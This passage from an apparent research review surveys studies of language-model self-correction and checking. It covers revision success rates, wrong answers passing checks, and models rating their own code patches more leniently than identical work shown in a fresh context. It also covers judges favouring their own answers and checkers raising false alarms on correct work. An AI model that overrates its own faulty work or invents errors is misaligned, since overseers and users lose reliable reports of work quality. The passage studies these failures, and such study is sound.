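Across the subtasks of BBEH, gains from a second pass tended to be larger where an answer was easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. That figure depends on the judgement of two language models, which rated how verifiable each subtask was. Stav and colleagues also tried word games, which often have no single right move. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The study did not compare a second pass with repeated attempts and a vote, so it shows that a second pass helps on some tasks, but not whether it helps more than voting would.

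### Wrong answers that pass the check

The scores above combine detection and repair, so a low repair share can mean that the model never noticed the error or that it noticed but failed to fix it. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026; not the first author of the 2023 study) examined the two stages separately for two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The 300 problems ranged from competition mathematics and logic to financial tables and software repair.

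In a small pilot, the models had to pause every three steps and go through a checklist about their progress. Huang audited 100 of these reflections and found that 90 were stock statements that everything was on track. Reflection changed an answer in only one of 120 runs. The main experiment compared nine kinds of check, including a written critique, running code, fixed rules about format and a second model. Huang reports that wrong answers passed 76% to 98% of the time, whatever the kind of check.

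That range is hard to interpret as a miss rate, the share of wrong answers that a checker fails to notice, because one of the nine checks had access to the right answer and still scored 87%. The figures may instead be the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since the models scored only about 20% on these problems, that share would be near 80% even for a check that accepted answers at random. Huang also counted any answer with less than full marks as wrong.

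Other counts in the study still support the conclusion that the system missed most errors. In the five versions for which Huang gives figures, it revised between 9 and 118 of the 300 answers. So few of the answers were right that it must have left more than half of the wrong ones unrevised in each version.

When the models did revise an answer, the revision seldom worked. Huang's text gives a success rate of 5% to 16%, but the accompanying figures range from 10.9% to 44.4%. The two highest rates come from only nine revisions each, and the rest lie between 10.9% and 16.3%. These rates may overstate repair, because they count every revised answer that ended up correct, including any that was already correct before revision. The large improvements in the study came from passing work to ordinary programs. Having the models write code for the mathematics and finance problems raised the average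 score to 28.0%, while no version that relied on checking scored above 20.5%.

Wrong answers can look acceptable because the equations in them are true. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, found this in one old and weak model, Llama-2-7B-chat from 2023. It failed 952 of 1,319 GSM8K problems. Hegde extracted the equations from each solution and checked them with a computer algebra program. In 67.1% of the failures, every equation was true.

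In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs for $18. The model instead wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The arithmetic in each line is correct, each line uses numbers from the problem or an earlier line, and the result is an amount of money, as the question requires. The error, as with Christina's $18 for gift bags, is in the choice of calculation.

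Hegde trained a detector on features of the written solution, such as false equations and unused numbers. It flagged 473 of the 952 wrong answers and 67 of the 367 right ones, a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. It flagged only 12% of the solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, a lower rate than for right solutions.

Hegde looked for such errors by treating the written solution as a program. Hegde replaced the numbers in the solution with variables, changed one quantity in the question, and compared the program's output with the model's answer to the changed question. This test needs no answer key. When the price of an egg in the duck problem rose from $2 to $5, the program gave 5 × 41 = 205, but the model answered 450. The mismatch suggests that the written steps don't describe a method the model reliably follows.

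Hegde could apply this test to 847 solutions. The test rejected 83.6% of the wrong ones but also 45.5% of the right ones, largely because the model often got the changed question wrong. Passing was more informative, since 60.6% of the solutions that passed were right, compared with 31.6% of all those tested. A model that misreads both versions of a question in the same way would pass, so the test checks consistency more directly than correctness.

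Better detection would not have helped this model much. Hegde had it retry the 540 answers that the first detector flagged, with worked examples chosen to suit the apparent type of error. The retries repaired 58 of the 473 wrong answers, a repair rate of 12.3%, and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones, a damage rate of 74.6%. The score rose by eight answers, which is within the range of chance. The earlier condition for revision to help, restated in terms of flags, is

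share of flags that are correct > damage rate ÷ (repair rate + damage rate)

At these rates, revision produces a net gain only if at least 86% of flags point to real errors, and the detector's 87.6% was barely enough. A perfect detector with the same 540 retries would have gained about 66 correct answers, assuming the same repair rate. When the model retried a problem it had already solved, it was right only about a quarter of the time, close to its average on the whole set, so the retry was effectively a fresh attempt.

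Hegde argues that there is nothing to repair in most failures, because at most 16% contain any correct steps before the first false equation. This figure probably understates how much could be saved. A solution can begin with sensible steps and then choose the wrong operation without containing a false equation, and Hegde's method classes such a solution as having no sound beginning.

### Why separate steps may help

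*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a way to keep the steps that come before an error. The model writes one complete step at a time, and a program adds each step to a numbered list. If a check rejects the final answer, the model reads the list and names the first wrong step. The program then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. For comparison, the same models wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and had to quote the passage where they went wrong. The tests covered eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

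With separate steps, 60% to 80% of cuts left only correct reasoning, compared with 30% to 45% for continuous text. In continuous text, the models tended to quote a passage that came after the first mistake. Steps may help partly because a mistake early in a paragraph can produce several odd statements later, and without clear boundaries the model may pick one of those instead of the original mistake. A numbered list makes the model consider each step in turn and lets it answer with a number instead of an exact quotation.

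But part of the difference may come from the measure. Choosing among ten steps is easier than choosing among hundreds of words. A cut that comes too early also counts as a success, so a model that always named step 1 would get a perfect score. The larger models did not do this, and their choices clustered around the reference location. Three stronger language models had judged where that location was, and all three agreed on the step in only 51% of cases.

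Models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer after a cut that removed every error as after one that left an error in place. Errors that are easy to locate may also be easy to repair, so the cut may not explain the whole difference. But it plausibly helps, because a model conditions each new step on the text before it, and deleting the error removes its influence. This may also explain why location hints hurt two of Li's three models. A hint that leaves the old solution in the context keeps the model close to its original reasoning, and a wrong hint directs it to a correct step.

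When the procedure used the answer key to decide which solutions needed correction, it scored 20% to 40% higher than ordinary reasoning, although some of that gain came from writing the solution in steps, before any correction. When the models had to decide for themselves, they flagged 68.3% of wrong answers but also 33.1% of right ones. Revision then repaired 6.2% of the wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of the right ones. Requiring nine separate checks to agree on an error cut the false-alarm rate to 5.4%, but detection fell to 34.7%. Revision still spoiled a larger share of the right answers than it repaired of the wrong ones.

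Restoring the model's first answer in two cases turned the overall loss into a gain. In the first case, the check rejected an answer but the model could find no wrong step. In the second, the check was still rejecting answers when the rounds ran out. When the first answer had been right, revision had made it wrong 51% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second. With this rule, the method outperformed Self-Refine and CoVe on every model except the smallest. The researchers appear to have chosen the rule after seeing where revision spoiled right answers, so the gain could be smaller on new problems.

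### What counts as a good repair

All these studies score a repair by its final answer. This is convenient, but it doesn't show whether the repair reached that answer for the right reason and left everything else intact, which a user would also want.

A right final answer usually, but not always, comes from sound reasoning. Hegde applied the changed-number test to 1,500 solutions, this time comparing the predictions with the true answers to the changed questions. The predictions were correct 77.9% of the time for solutions with a right final answer and 7.2% of the time for those with a wrong one. Some of the right-answer solutions that failed the test may have been sound but not properly represented by the program, while others probably reached the right number by steps that don't work in general. Running the same test on revised solutions would show whether a revision fixed the reasoning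 or only reached the right answer by luck.

Even that test would not check the explanation. GPT-3.5's revised calculation for Christina's party gives the right cost for any number of guests, so it would pass, although the model identified the wrong sentence as the source of its mistake. This hardly matters to a user who wants only the total, but it matters a great deal to someone who relies on the explanation to correct other work with the same error. Scoring the location of the error separately, as the stepwise study does, would detect the faulty explanation. Kumaran and colleagues' verify-then-correct study, covered in "Measurements of confidence and of internal activity", examines what models detect about an error before they revise.

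Damage inside a single answer is harder to count than damage across a set of answers. If a model removes one wrong name from its list of New York politicians but also drops two right ones, a test that scores only error removal would count the revision as a success. A report or a program has many more parts that a revision can break, as "Agents working without an outside check" discusses for coding agents. To count this damage, a tester would have to identify the correct parts of the original before the revision and recheck each one afterwards.

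## Comparisons of the same work shown as the model's own or as another's

Tsui planted the same error in two positions to see whether models would recover from it. A similar comparison can show whether a model rates its own finished work too highly. Presenting the work differently, such as by hiding its author, can remove that leniency if the rating depends on how the work is presented, but not otherwise.

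### The same patch in three settings

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One of their tests uses SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from software projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had not solved, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote one patch per problem and rated how correct the patch was on a ten-point scale, without seeing the test results.

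The models rated patches in three settings. In the first, the user asked the model to write a patch and rate it in the same reply. In the second, the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the user started a new conversation by presenting the patch as a proposed fix, without naming its author. The scoring guide was the same in all three.

The table gives the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches. The last two columns convert AUROC into sensitivity and misses, assuming the evidence follows two equally wide bell curves.

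| Setting | AUROC | Sensitivity d′ | Failing patches missed at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 3.3 | 2% |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 1.7 | 33% |

On this assumption, at an AUROC of 0.92 the checker would miss about a quarter of the failing patches instead of one in fifty.

When a patch appeared in the model's own turn, ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. If all ratings had risen equally, a stricter cut-off would have solved the problem. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference, because a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. Even so, a user can't tell a passing patch from a failing one if both receive a 10.

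Khullar and colleagues also found that models raised their correctness ratings for the options they had chosen in multiple-choice questions, but this effect was weaker and varied more between models. The researchers compare it to choice-supportive bias in people, who tend to remember the options they chose more favourably than the ones they rejected.

### Why fixed examples miss the effect

Developers often test a checker on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues show how this can mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches, which the researchers had placed in Claude's own earlier turn. In the same format, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 when it rated its own patches. A developer who saw only the first result would conclude that asking for a rating as a follow-up question does no harm.

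These two figures differ in both the checker and the pairing of checker and author, so they can't settle the question alone. A larger comparison, in which the models rated one another's patches, gives better evidence. Showing a patch in the checker's own turn instead of in a fresh context raised its rating mainly when the checker had written it.

The leniency therefore depends on both who wrote the patch and whose turn it appears in. GPT-5 rated its own patches accurately when they appeared in a user's message, and Claude rated another model's patches accurately when they appeared in its own turn. This makes it unlikely that the follow-up question alone raises ratings. Khullar and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own work, but haven't identified the mechanism.

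A fixed set can also lead a developer to choose the wrong cut-off. Suppose the developer approves patches rated 8 or higher because almost no failing patch in the test set scored that high. Once the model rates its own patches, more of the failing ones will reach 8, and the system will approve them.

### Naming the author

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether stated authorship changes the ratings when the patch appears in a fresh context. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten. These ratings measured the security risk of unsafe patches, so they are only indirect evidence about correctness ratings.

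Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that naming the author affected models' judgments in a matter of taste. They had ten models repeatedly choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Because every model chose from the same sentences, the selections did not reveal its writing style. The models then rated selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

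For each judge, Chae and colleagues picked 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had rated almost equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection labelled as "your own selection" and as "another language model". Ratings averaged 0.43 points higher under the first label, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges favoured that label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six raised scores under "your own" and lowered them under "another".

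The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point out of ten is about 5%. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by only 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and it lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. Telling a model who wrote something probably has a small effect, at least on subjective judgements. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with a checkable right answer, where a label might matter less.

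### Choosing one's own answer

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output when it chooses among several. This differs from the leniency in the patch experiment, where the work stays the same and only its presentation changes. A model may also be right to prefer its own answers, if they are better than the alternatives.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined cases in which a judge had answered worse than a rival model. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with one from a third model that had also done worse than the rival, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. Any self-preference should appear only in the first measurement.

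On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so 19 percentage points of the vote depended on who wrote the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures were 35.5% and about 35.2%. Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained when they replaced the judge's own answer with another model's. The results were similar, though less precise, when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. Most of what looked like favouritism therefore occurred because the judges had difficulty telling which answer was better. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the remaining self-preference in some models and increased it in others.

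Self-preference can also persist when the answers are unlabelled. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the rank a model gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias was two places.

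In a study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. When the researchers revealed which model wrote each answer for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The study had no answer key, so it can't show whether a model or the other judges ranked that model's answers more accurately. One plausible explanation for the bias is that a model includes what it considers important in a clinical answer and later rewards the answer for including it, which it could do without being told who wrote the answer.

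Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found no overall self-preference for unlabelled story selections after controlling for each selection's quality and each judge's severity. That result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The findings may differ because the medical answers contained each model's own wording and reasoning, while the story selections contained only sentences from the common list.

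### Errors that author and checker share

Checking work in a fresh context doesn't help when the checker shares the author's mistake, such as a false fact learned in training. Such mistakes may be common, since the small models in Tsui's tests rarely corrected their own natural errors even when the errors appeared in a user's message.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models checking their own answers with models checking others'. The study covers 37 models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Every prompt gave the checker the role of a teacher and labelled the work as a student's answer, so neither the answer's position nor its label marked it as the checker's own.

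Lu and colleagues measure the value of a checker by its gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The checker in the first example of "How to score a checker" accepts 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 90% of the answers it accepts are right. The model that produced the answers was right 80% of the time, so the gain is 10 percentage points. If the checker missed 120 of the 200 wrong answers instead of 80, the gain would fall to 5.7 points. The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the model kept producing new answers until the checker accepted one. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts, and found that the gain predicted the actual improvement well.

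Gains were smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked other models from its family, such as a Qwen3 model of another size, and largest when it checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer of those from unrelated models. Training in reasoning made Qwen3 models much better at solving problems, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking themselves.

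Lu and colleagues scored how similar different models' solutions were. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, both within and between families. Between families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. The researchers conclude that checkers are biased towards reasoning like their own. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that similar models lack the same knowledge and so make and overlook the same mistakes.

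Self-checking also brings small gains because reasoning models have often checked their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, those left for a second check will mostly be ones it can't recognise.

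The comparison between families is also affected by differences in the ability of the models being checked. When a strong model checks itself, there is little to correct, since a model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. When it checks other families, the average includes weaker models, which have more room to improve and may make more obvious mistakes. The study therefore doesn't show how much a strong model would benefit if an unrelated model of the same ability checked its answers instead.

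### Continuing, rating and flagging

Two findings about reasoning models seem to conflict. In Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, reasoning models that continued from a planted error did about as well whether the error was in their own turn or in a user's message. Yet Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning models, including GPT-5, rated work more leniently when it was presented as their own. They also found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating a patch did not consistently reduce its leniency.

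One possible explanation is that a model has to use the earlier steps to continue a solution, but can rate a finished one without working through them. When the model continues a solution, a wrong number may soon produce a result that doesn't fit.

The difference in task does help to explain the large blind spot in Tsui's models without extended reasoning. Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating, whereas Tsui didn't ask the models to check anything. Those models often failed to correct other authors' errors placed in their own turn, while Khullar's models generally rated other authors' patches placed there about as they did in a fresh context.

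For reasoning models, the origin of the errors may be enough to explain the conflict. Tsui planted errors that the models had not made, while models rated correctness leniently mainly when the patches were their own. A reasoning model could therefore correct another author's error placed in its own turn and still overrate its own faulty patch, even if continuing a response and rating one worked the same way. The evidence on the amount of reasoning is also narrow, because it comes from one model's ratings of security risk.

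*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, covered in "Tests on correct work", found that one of three models raised more false alarms when an earlier exchange appeared as a separate turn. That exchange concerned a different problem from the one under review, so the result doesn't show that models judge their own work more harshly. Even if a model raised more false alarms on its own correct work, it could still be too lenient on its own faulty work, because false alarms occur only on correct work and missed errors only on faulty work.

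None of these studies compared the three tasks on the same work. A direct test would take patches that a reasoning model had written, place each one in the model's own turn or in a user's message, and ask the model to continue, rate or flag the patch. The continuation test would need several attempts from each starting point, because a single attempt that ends in an error does not show how often the model would recover.

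### Hiding the author from a self-check

When a model reviews its own code, the simplest precaution is to start a new conversation and present the work in a user's message without naming an author. In the test with GPT-5's patches, this raised AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99. It takes more computation than asking a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation. The new message must also include the task and any evidence the checker needs, which may be a lot for an agent that has worked for hours. The section "Agents working without an outside check" covers self-review in that setting.

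Removing the author's name isn't enough if the work stays in the model's own turn, because the turn itself marks the work as the model's. Falsely attributing the work to another model might lead a checker to raise more false alarms on correct code. In the story experiment, eight of the ten judges gave lower ratings to stories labelled "another language model" than to stories with no label. A checker might react to code in the same way, so it's safer to give no author.

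Even a fully blinded checker can recognise its own style, apply the same questionable standards or lack the same knowledge. For errors that come from shared knowledge, a model from another family is a better choice than a fresh copy of the author, provided it is good at the task. Lu and colleagues found that weaker solvers were generally less accurate checkers. In their tests, checking also improved results more in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

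## Tests on correct work: how often models report errors that are not there

A checker from another model family may not share the author's mistakes, but it can still report errors in correct work. One likely cause is a request that implies there is an error. A model asked to find the error in a solution can't follow the instruction without naming one, and nearly every solution contains something to object to, such as an unexplained step. Another possible cause is that correct work can look like faulty work. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes models that flagged safe functions in computer programs as vulnerable. An audit found a reasoning error behind 98% of these flags, and the models reasoned in the same faulty way whether or not a function was vulnerable.

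Only tests on correct solutions can reveal that a checker invents errors. If a solution is faulty and the checker invents an error instead of finding the real one, its verdict is still "incorrect", and the tester counts this as a detection.

### Solutions that people had found correct

In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) tested three open models on worked solutions from ProcessBench, where human annotators had either marked the first wrong step or confirmed that every step was right. They selected 929 correct and 929 faulty solutions, with equal numbers of each from every source. The problems ranged from school mathematics to olympiad level. The models had to say whether each solution contained an error and, if so, give the first wrong step and up to 40 words of evidence. The prompt did not imply that there was an error,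 and extended reasoning was off.

The table gives the baseline results, with false-alarm rates from 465 of the correct solutions. The last three columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c | Share of flags that are right if 1 solution in 10 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% | 18.5% | 2.2 | −0.2 | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% | 23.2% | 2.0 | −0.3 | 30% |
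| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% | 69.1% | 1.4 | −1.2 | 13% |

Ministral looks like the best checker of the three on the faulty solutions alone, but it ranks last on the correct solutions used as controls, where it reported errors in more than two-thirds of its verdicts.

The formulas from "How to score a checker" show that Ministral flags solutions much more readily than Qwen3.6-27B and is also worse at telling faulty ones from correct ones. For Qwen, z(0.908) is 1.33 and z(0.185) is −0.90, so d′ is 1.33 + 0.90, or about 2.2, and c is −½ (1.33 − 0.90), or about −0.2. For Ministral, z(0.969) is 1.87 and z(0.691) is 0.50, so d′ is about 1.4 and c is about −1.2.

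Suppose that 100 of 1,000 solutions are faulty. Qwen3.6-27B would flag 91 of them and about 167 of the 900 correct ones, so about 35% of its flags would be right. Ministral would flag 97 faulty solutions and 622 correct ones, so about 13% of its flags would be right. If half the solutions were faulty, 83% of Qwen's flags and 58% of Ministral's would be right. A test with equal numbers of faulty and correct solutions therefore makes both models' flags look far more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Raising Ministral's threshold for flagging would help only somewhat. If its d′ stayed the same and its c were zero, it would flag 75% of faulty solutions and 25% of correct ones, and about a quarter of its flags would be right.

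Ministral's detection rate may also overstate how well it finds errors. Mazaheri and Mazaheri counted any "incorrect" verdict on a faulty solution as a detection, even if the model pointed to the wrong step. A model that marks most correct solutions as incorrect will probably also flag sound steps in many faulty ones.

An alarm counts as false only if the annotators were right to mark the solution correct, so one of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's alarms by hand. In 41 cases the objection was simply wrong. In eight, a strict reader could have objected to a gap in the explanation, and in one the annotators had probably missed a real error. In one of the wrong objections, Ministral wrote that 5 trees × 6 lemons a year × 10 years = 300 "is correct" but called the treatment of the units logically inconsistent. If only the 82% that were simply wrong count as false alarms, Ministral's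 rate is still about 57%. None of the 21 alarms about arithmetic or algebra was defensible, while 7 of the 20 about logic were. One person made all these judgements, and they cover only one model.

Extended reasoning cut the false-alarm rates of the two Qwen models from 18.5% and 23.2% to 6.3% and 5.9%. If one solution in ten were faulty and Qwen3.6-27B still detected about 90% of errors, about 61% of its flags would be right, up from 35%. With extended reasoning, the models wrote about 18 times as much text, and some of their answers reached the length limit. Ministral had no reasoning mode to test.

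### How an earlier audit changes the next one

Mazaheri and Mazaheri designed their study mainly to test whether a model's earlier work affects its verdicts on new solutions. Before showing the model a solution, they gave it a completed exchange about a different problem, in which the model had audited a solution and then written a corrected one. For comparison, they used an exchange of the same length in which the model had only restated a problem in its own words. The request to check the new solution was the same in both cases, and they repeated the experiment with five wordings of it, such as "Give your audit" and "Audit the solution now".

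The earlier audit and repair lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the restated problem. To find out why, the researchers also measured detection on the faulty solutions, comparing the audit with no earlier exchange. The threshold for reporting an error (c) rose in all 15 combinations, and the rise was significant in 13 after correction for the number of tests. Sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly in any, but it may still have changed. Its estimated change was slightly positive in 13 combinations, and the smallest detectable change was twice as large for d′ as for c.

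The higher threshold helped somewhat because these models had been flagging errors too readily. With the main wording, Ministral's false-alarm rate fell by 6.5 points and its detection rate by 1.2. If one solution in ten were faulty, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 13.5% to 14.5% for Ministral and from 35% to 39% for Qwen3.6-27B. With reasoning on, the threshold still rose, but balanced accuracy did not improve. A checker that already misses too many errors would do worse after the same shift. An automated system that audits many items in a single conversation could therefore behave differently from the checker its developers tested in fresh conversations.

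With all five wordings, an earlier audit that found an error lowered Ministral's false alarms by 4 to 6 points more than an ordinary earlier audit did. Ministral therefore wasn't simply repeating its previous verdict, which should have made it flag more errors. The other two models provide little evidence on this question. In 37 of 50 cases where Qwen3.6-27B was supposed to have repaired a faulty solution, its "repair" still ended by calling the solution correct.

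Explicit instructions also changed the false-alarm rate, but by very different amounts. The researchers told the models that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that people criticise reviewers more for reporting a harmless error than for missing a real one. This lowered the rate by 13.9 points on Ministral, 4.1 on Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though the last change could be due to chance. A strict instruction raised the rate on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 12.3 points. A developer can't assume that asking for caution will have the same effect on a different model.

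The 15 out of 15 result comes from models selected for responsiveness. Before testing any hypothesis, the researchers tried three extra instructions on five models and kept those whose false-alarm rate responded to at least one. They left out two Gemma 4 models that responded to none. On the larger of these, an earlier audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points, the opposite of the main result. The study also tested only open models on mathematics, so the rates may not apply to the strongest commercial systems or to checks of code and prose.

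### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A small change in the request can have a much larger effect than an earlier conversation. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met the stated requirement. The simplest prompt asked only for yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the model to explain why and then fix the code if its answer was no. Jin and Chen use "false negative" for what this report calls a false alarm.

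The table shows the rates with the simplest prompt and with the prompt that asked for a fix. The tasks come from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

| Model | Misses, yes or no only | Misses, with fix | False alarms, yes or no only | False alarms, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 0% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 5.4% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% | 7.7% | 34.7% | 39.6% |

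Asking GPT-4o for a fix eliminated 19 misses but added 267 false alarms, about 14 for each miss prevented. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to tell good programs from bad (d′) was 1.3 with either prompt, but its c fell from −0.86 to −0.96, which means the request made the model readier to report errors. With the half-item adjustment for rates of 0%, GPT-4o's d′ fell from about 2.2 to 1.9 and its c from −0.7 to −2.1.

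Across all three sets of tasks, every model raised more false alarms when asked for a fix than when asked the plain question. Asking only for an explanation had a less consistent effect. It doubled GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on MBPP to 74.1%, but lowered the rate of one open model, Mistral Small, from 60.9% to 47.8%. The prompt for a fix asked for the verdict before the explanation and the new code. If the models followed that order, writing the explanation can't have caused the extra false alarms, so the request itself must have made the models more likely to reject correct code, perhaps because it suggests that the code needs fixing.

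Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false alarms. Nearly half were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that the task didn't contain. False claims about boundary cases made up 13%, and misreadings of the task 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some verdicts contradicted the models' own explanations. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it usually rejected a program while defending it in the explanation, whereas Gemini more often approved a program and then described a fault in it. GPT-4o was also the judge of these contradictions.

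Some of the objections may have been reasonable, because a short task description can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's correct program follows only one. This ambiguity would inflate every model's false-alarm rate, but it can't explain why a model rejects far more of the same programs when prompted for a fix.

To reduce false alarms, Jin and Chen ran the original program and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests. If the original passed and the fix either made no difference or broke something, they overturned the model's rejection. On MBPP, this cut the average false-alarm rate from 69.0% to 28.9%, with a small rise in misses for most models. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which determine whether a program is correct, so the procedure had access to the answers. The gain therefore shows what a good set of tests can achieve rather than what the model could do by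 itself.

Jin and Chen's result seems to conflict with the earlier-audit result, since Jin and Chen linked repair to more false alarms and the earlier-audit result links it to fewer. The timing of the repair probably explains the difference. Jin and Chen asked for a repair of the program under review, while the repair in the other study was already finished and concerned a different problem. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri told Qwen3.6-27B that it would have to repair the current solution only if it reported an error, its false-alarm rate was about 3 points higher than when it had to write the corrected solution either way. Jin and Chen also found an increase, whereas one would expect a model trying to avoid work to raise fewer false alarms.

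### Checkers that lean towards accepting

*Checking the Checkers*, which draws on 58 studies, finds that language models used as graders in training tend to accept wrong answers. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.4 and a c of about +0.3. Ministral has the same d′ but a c of −1.2, which means it objects more readily. On the same problems, a program that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, typically because of how they were written.

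This is partly because graders usually compare a final answer with a reference answer, which gives them much less text to object to. The ProcessBench checkers had to approve every step without a reference answer. The review concludes that whether a checker tends to miss real errors or report false ones depends on what it checks and who built it.

The difficulty of the work also affects the false-alarm rate. In one study in the review, a checker without reference answers rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A tester who took clean controls only from easy problems would conclude that false alarms are rare. The same checker's detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as stronger models produced the answers, so both rates can get worse when a user most needs the check.

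Whether misses or false alarms do more harm depends on how the checker is used. When its verdicts are used as training rewards, misses do more harm because they teach the model to repeat wrong answers. In one experiment on writing code, a model trained with accurate verdicts scored 20.8. With Youden's J held at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses. When a person has to investigate every flag, false alarms are usually the bigger problem. They can also lead agents to make needless changes (see "Agents working without an outside check").

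Checking references for invented citations is an example of that second use. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 12 language models on real bibliographic entries and on entries with a fault, such as a made-up title or another paper's authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both caught about 91% of the faulty entries, but Claude wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real ones and DeepSeek 70.2%. If 2% of references were faulty, about one in ten of Claude's flags would be right, compared with one in 39 of DeepSeek's.

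Kim and colleagues also tried four wordings of the prompt on four models. Changing only the wording moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Published false-alarm rates are therefore more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how many false alarms it will raise with a different prompt.

Unfamiliar work caused many of the false alarms. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of real entries from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which probably appeared after its training data ended. When the model could run up to five database searches per entry, detection rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but false alarms on the older entries also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database lacks many real papers.

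### How many clean controls, and how clean

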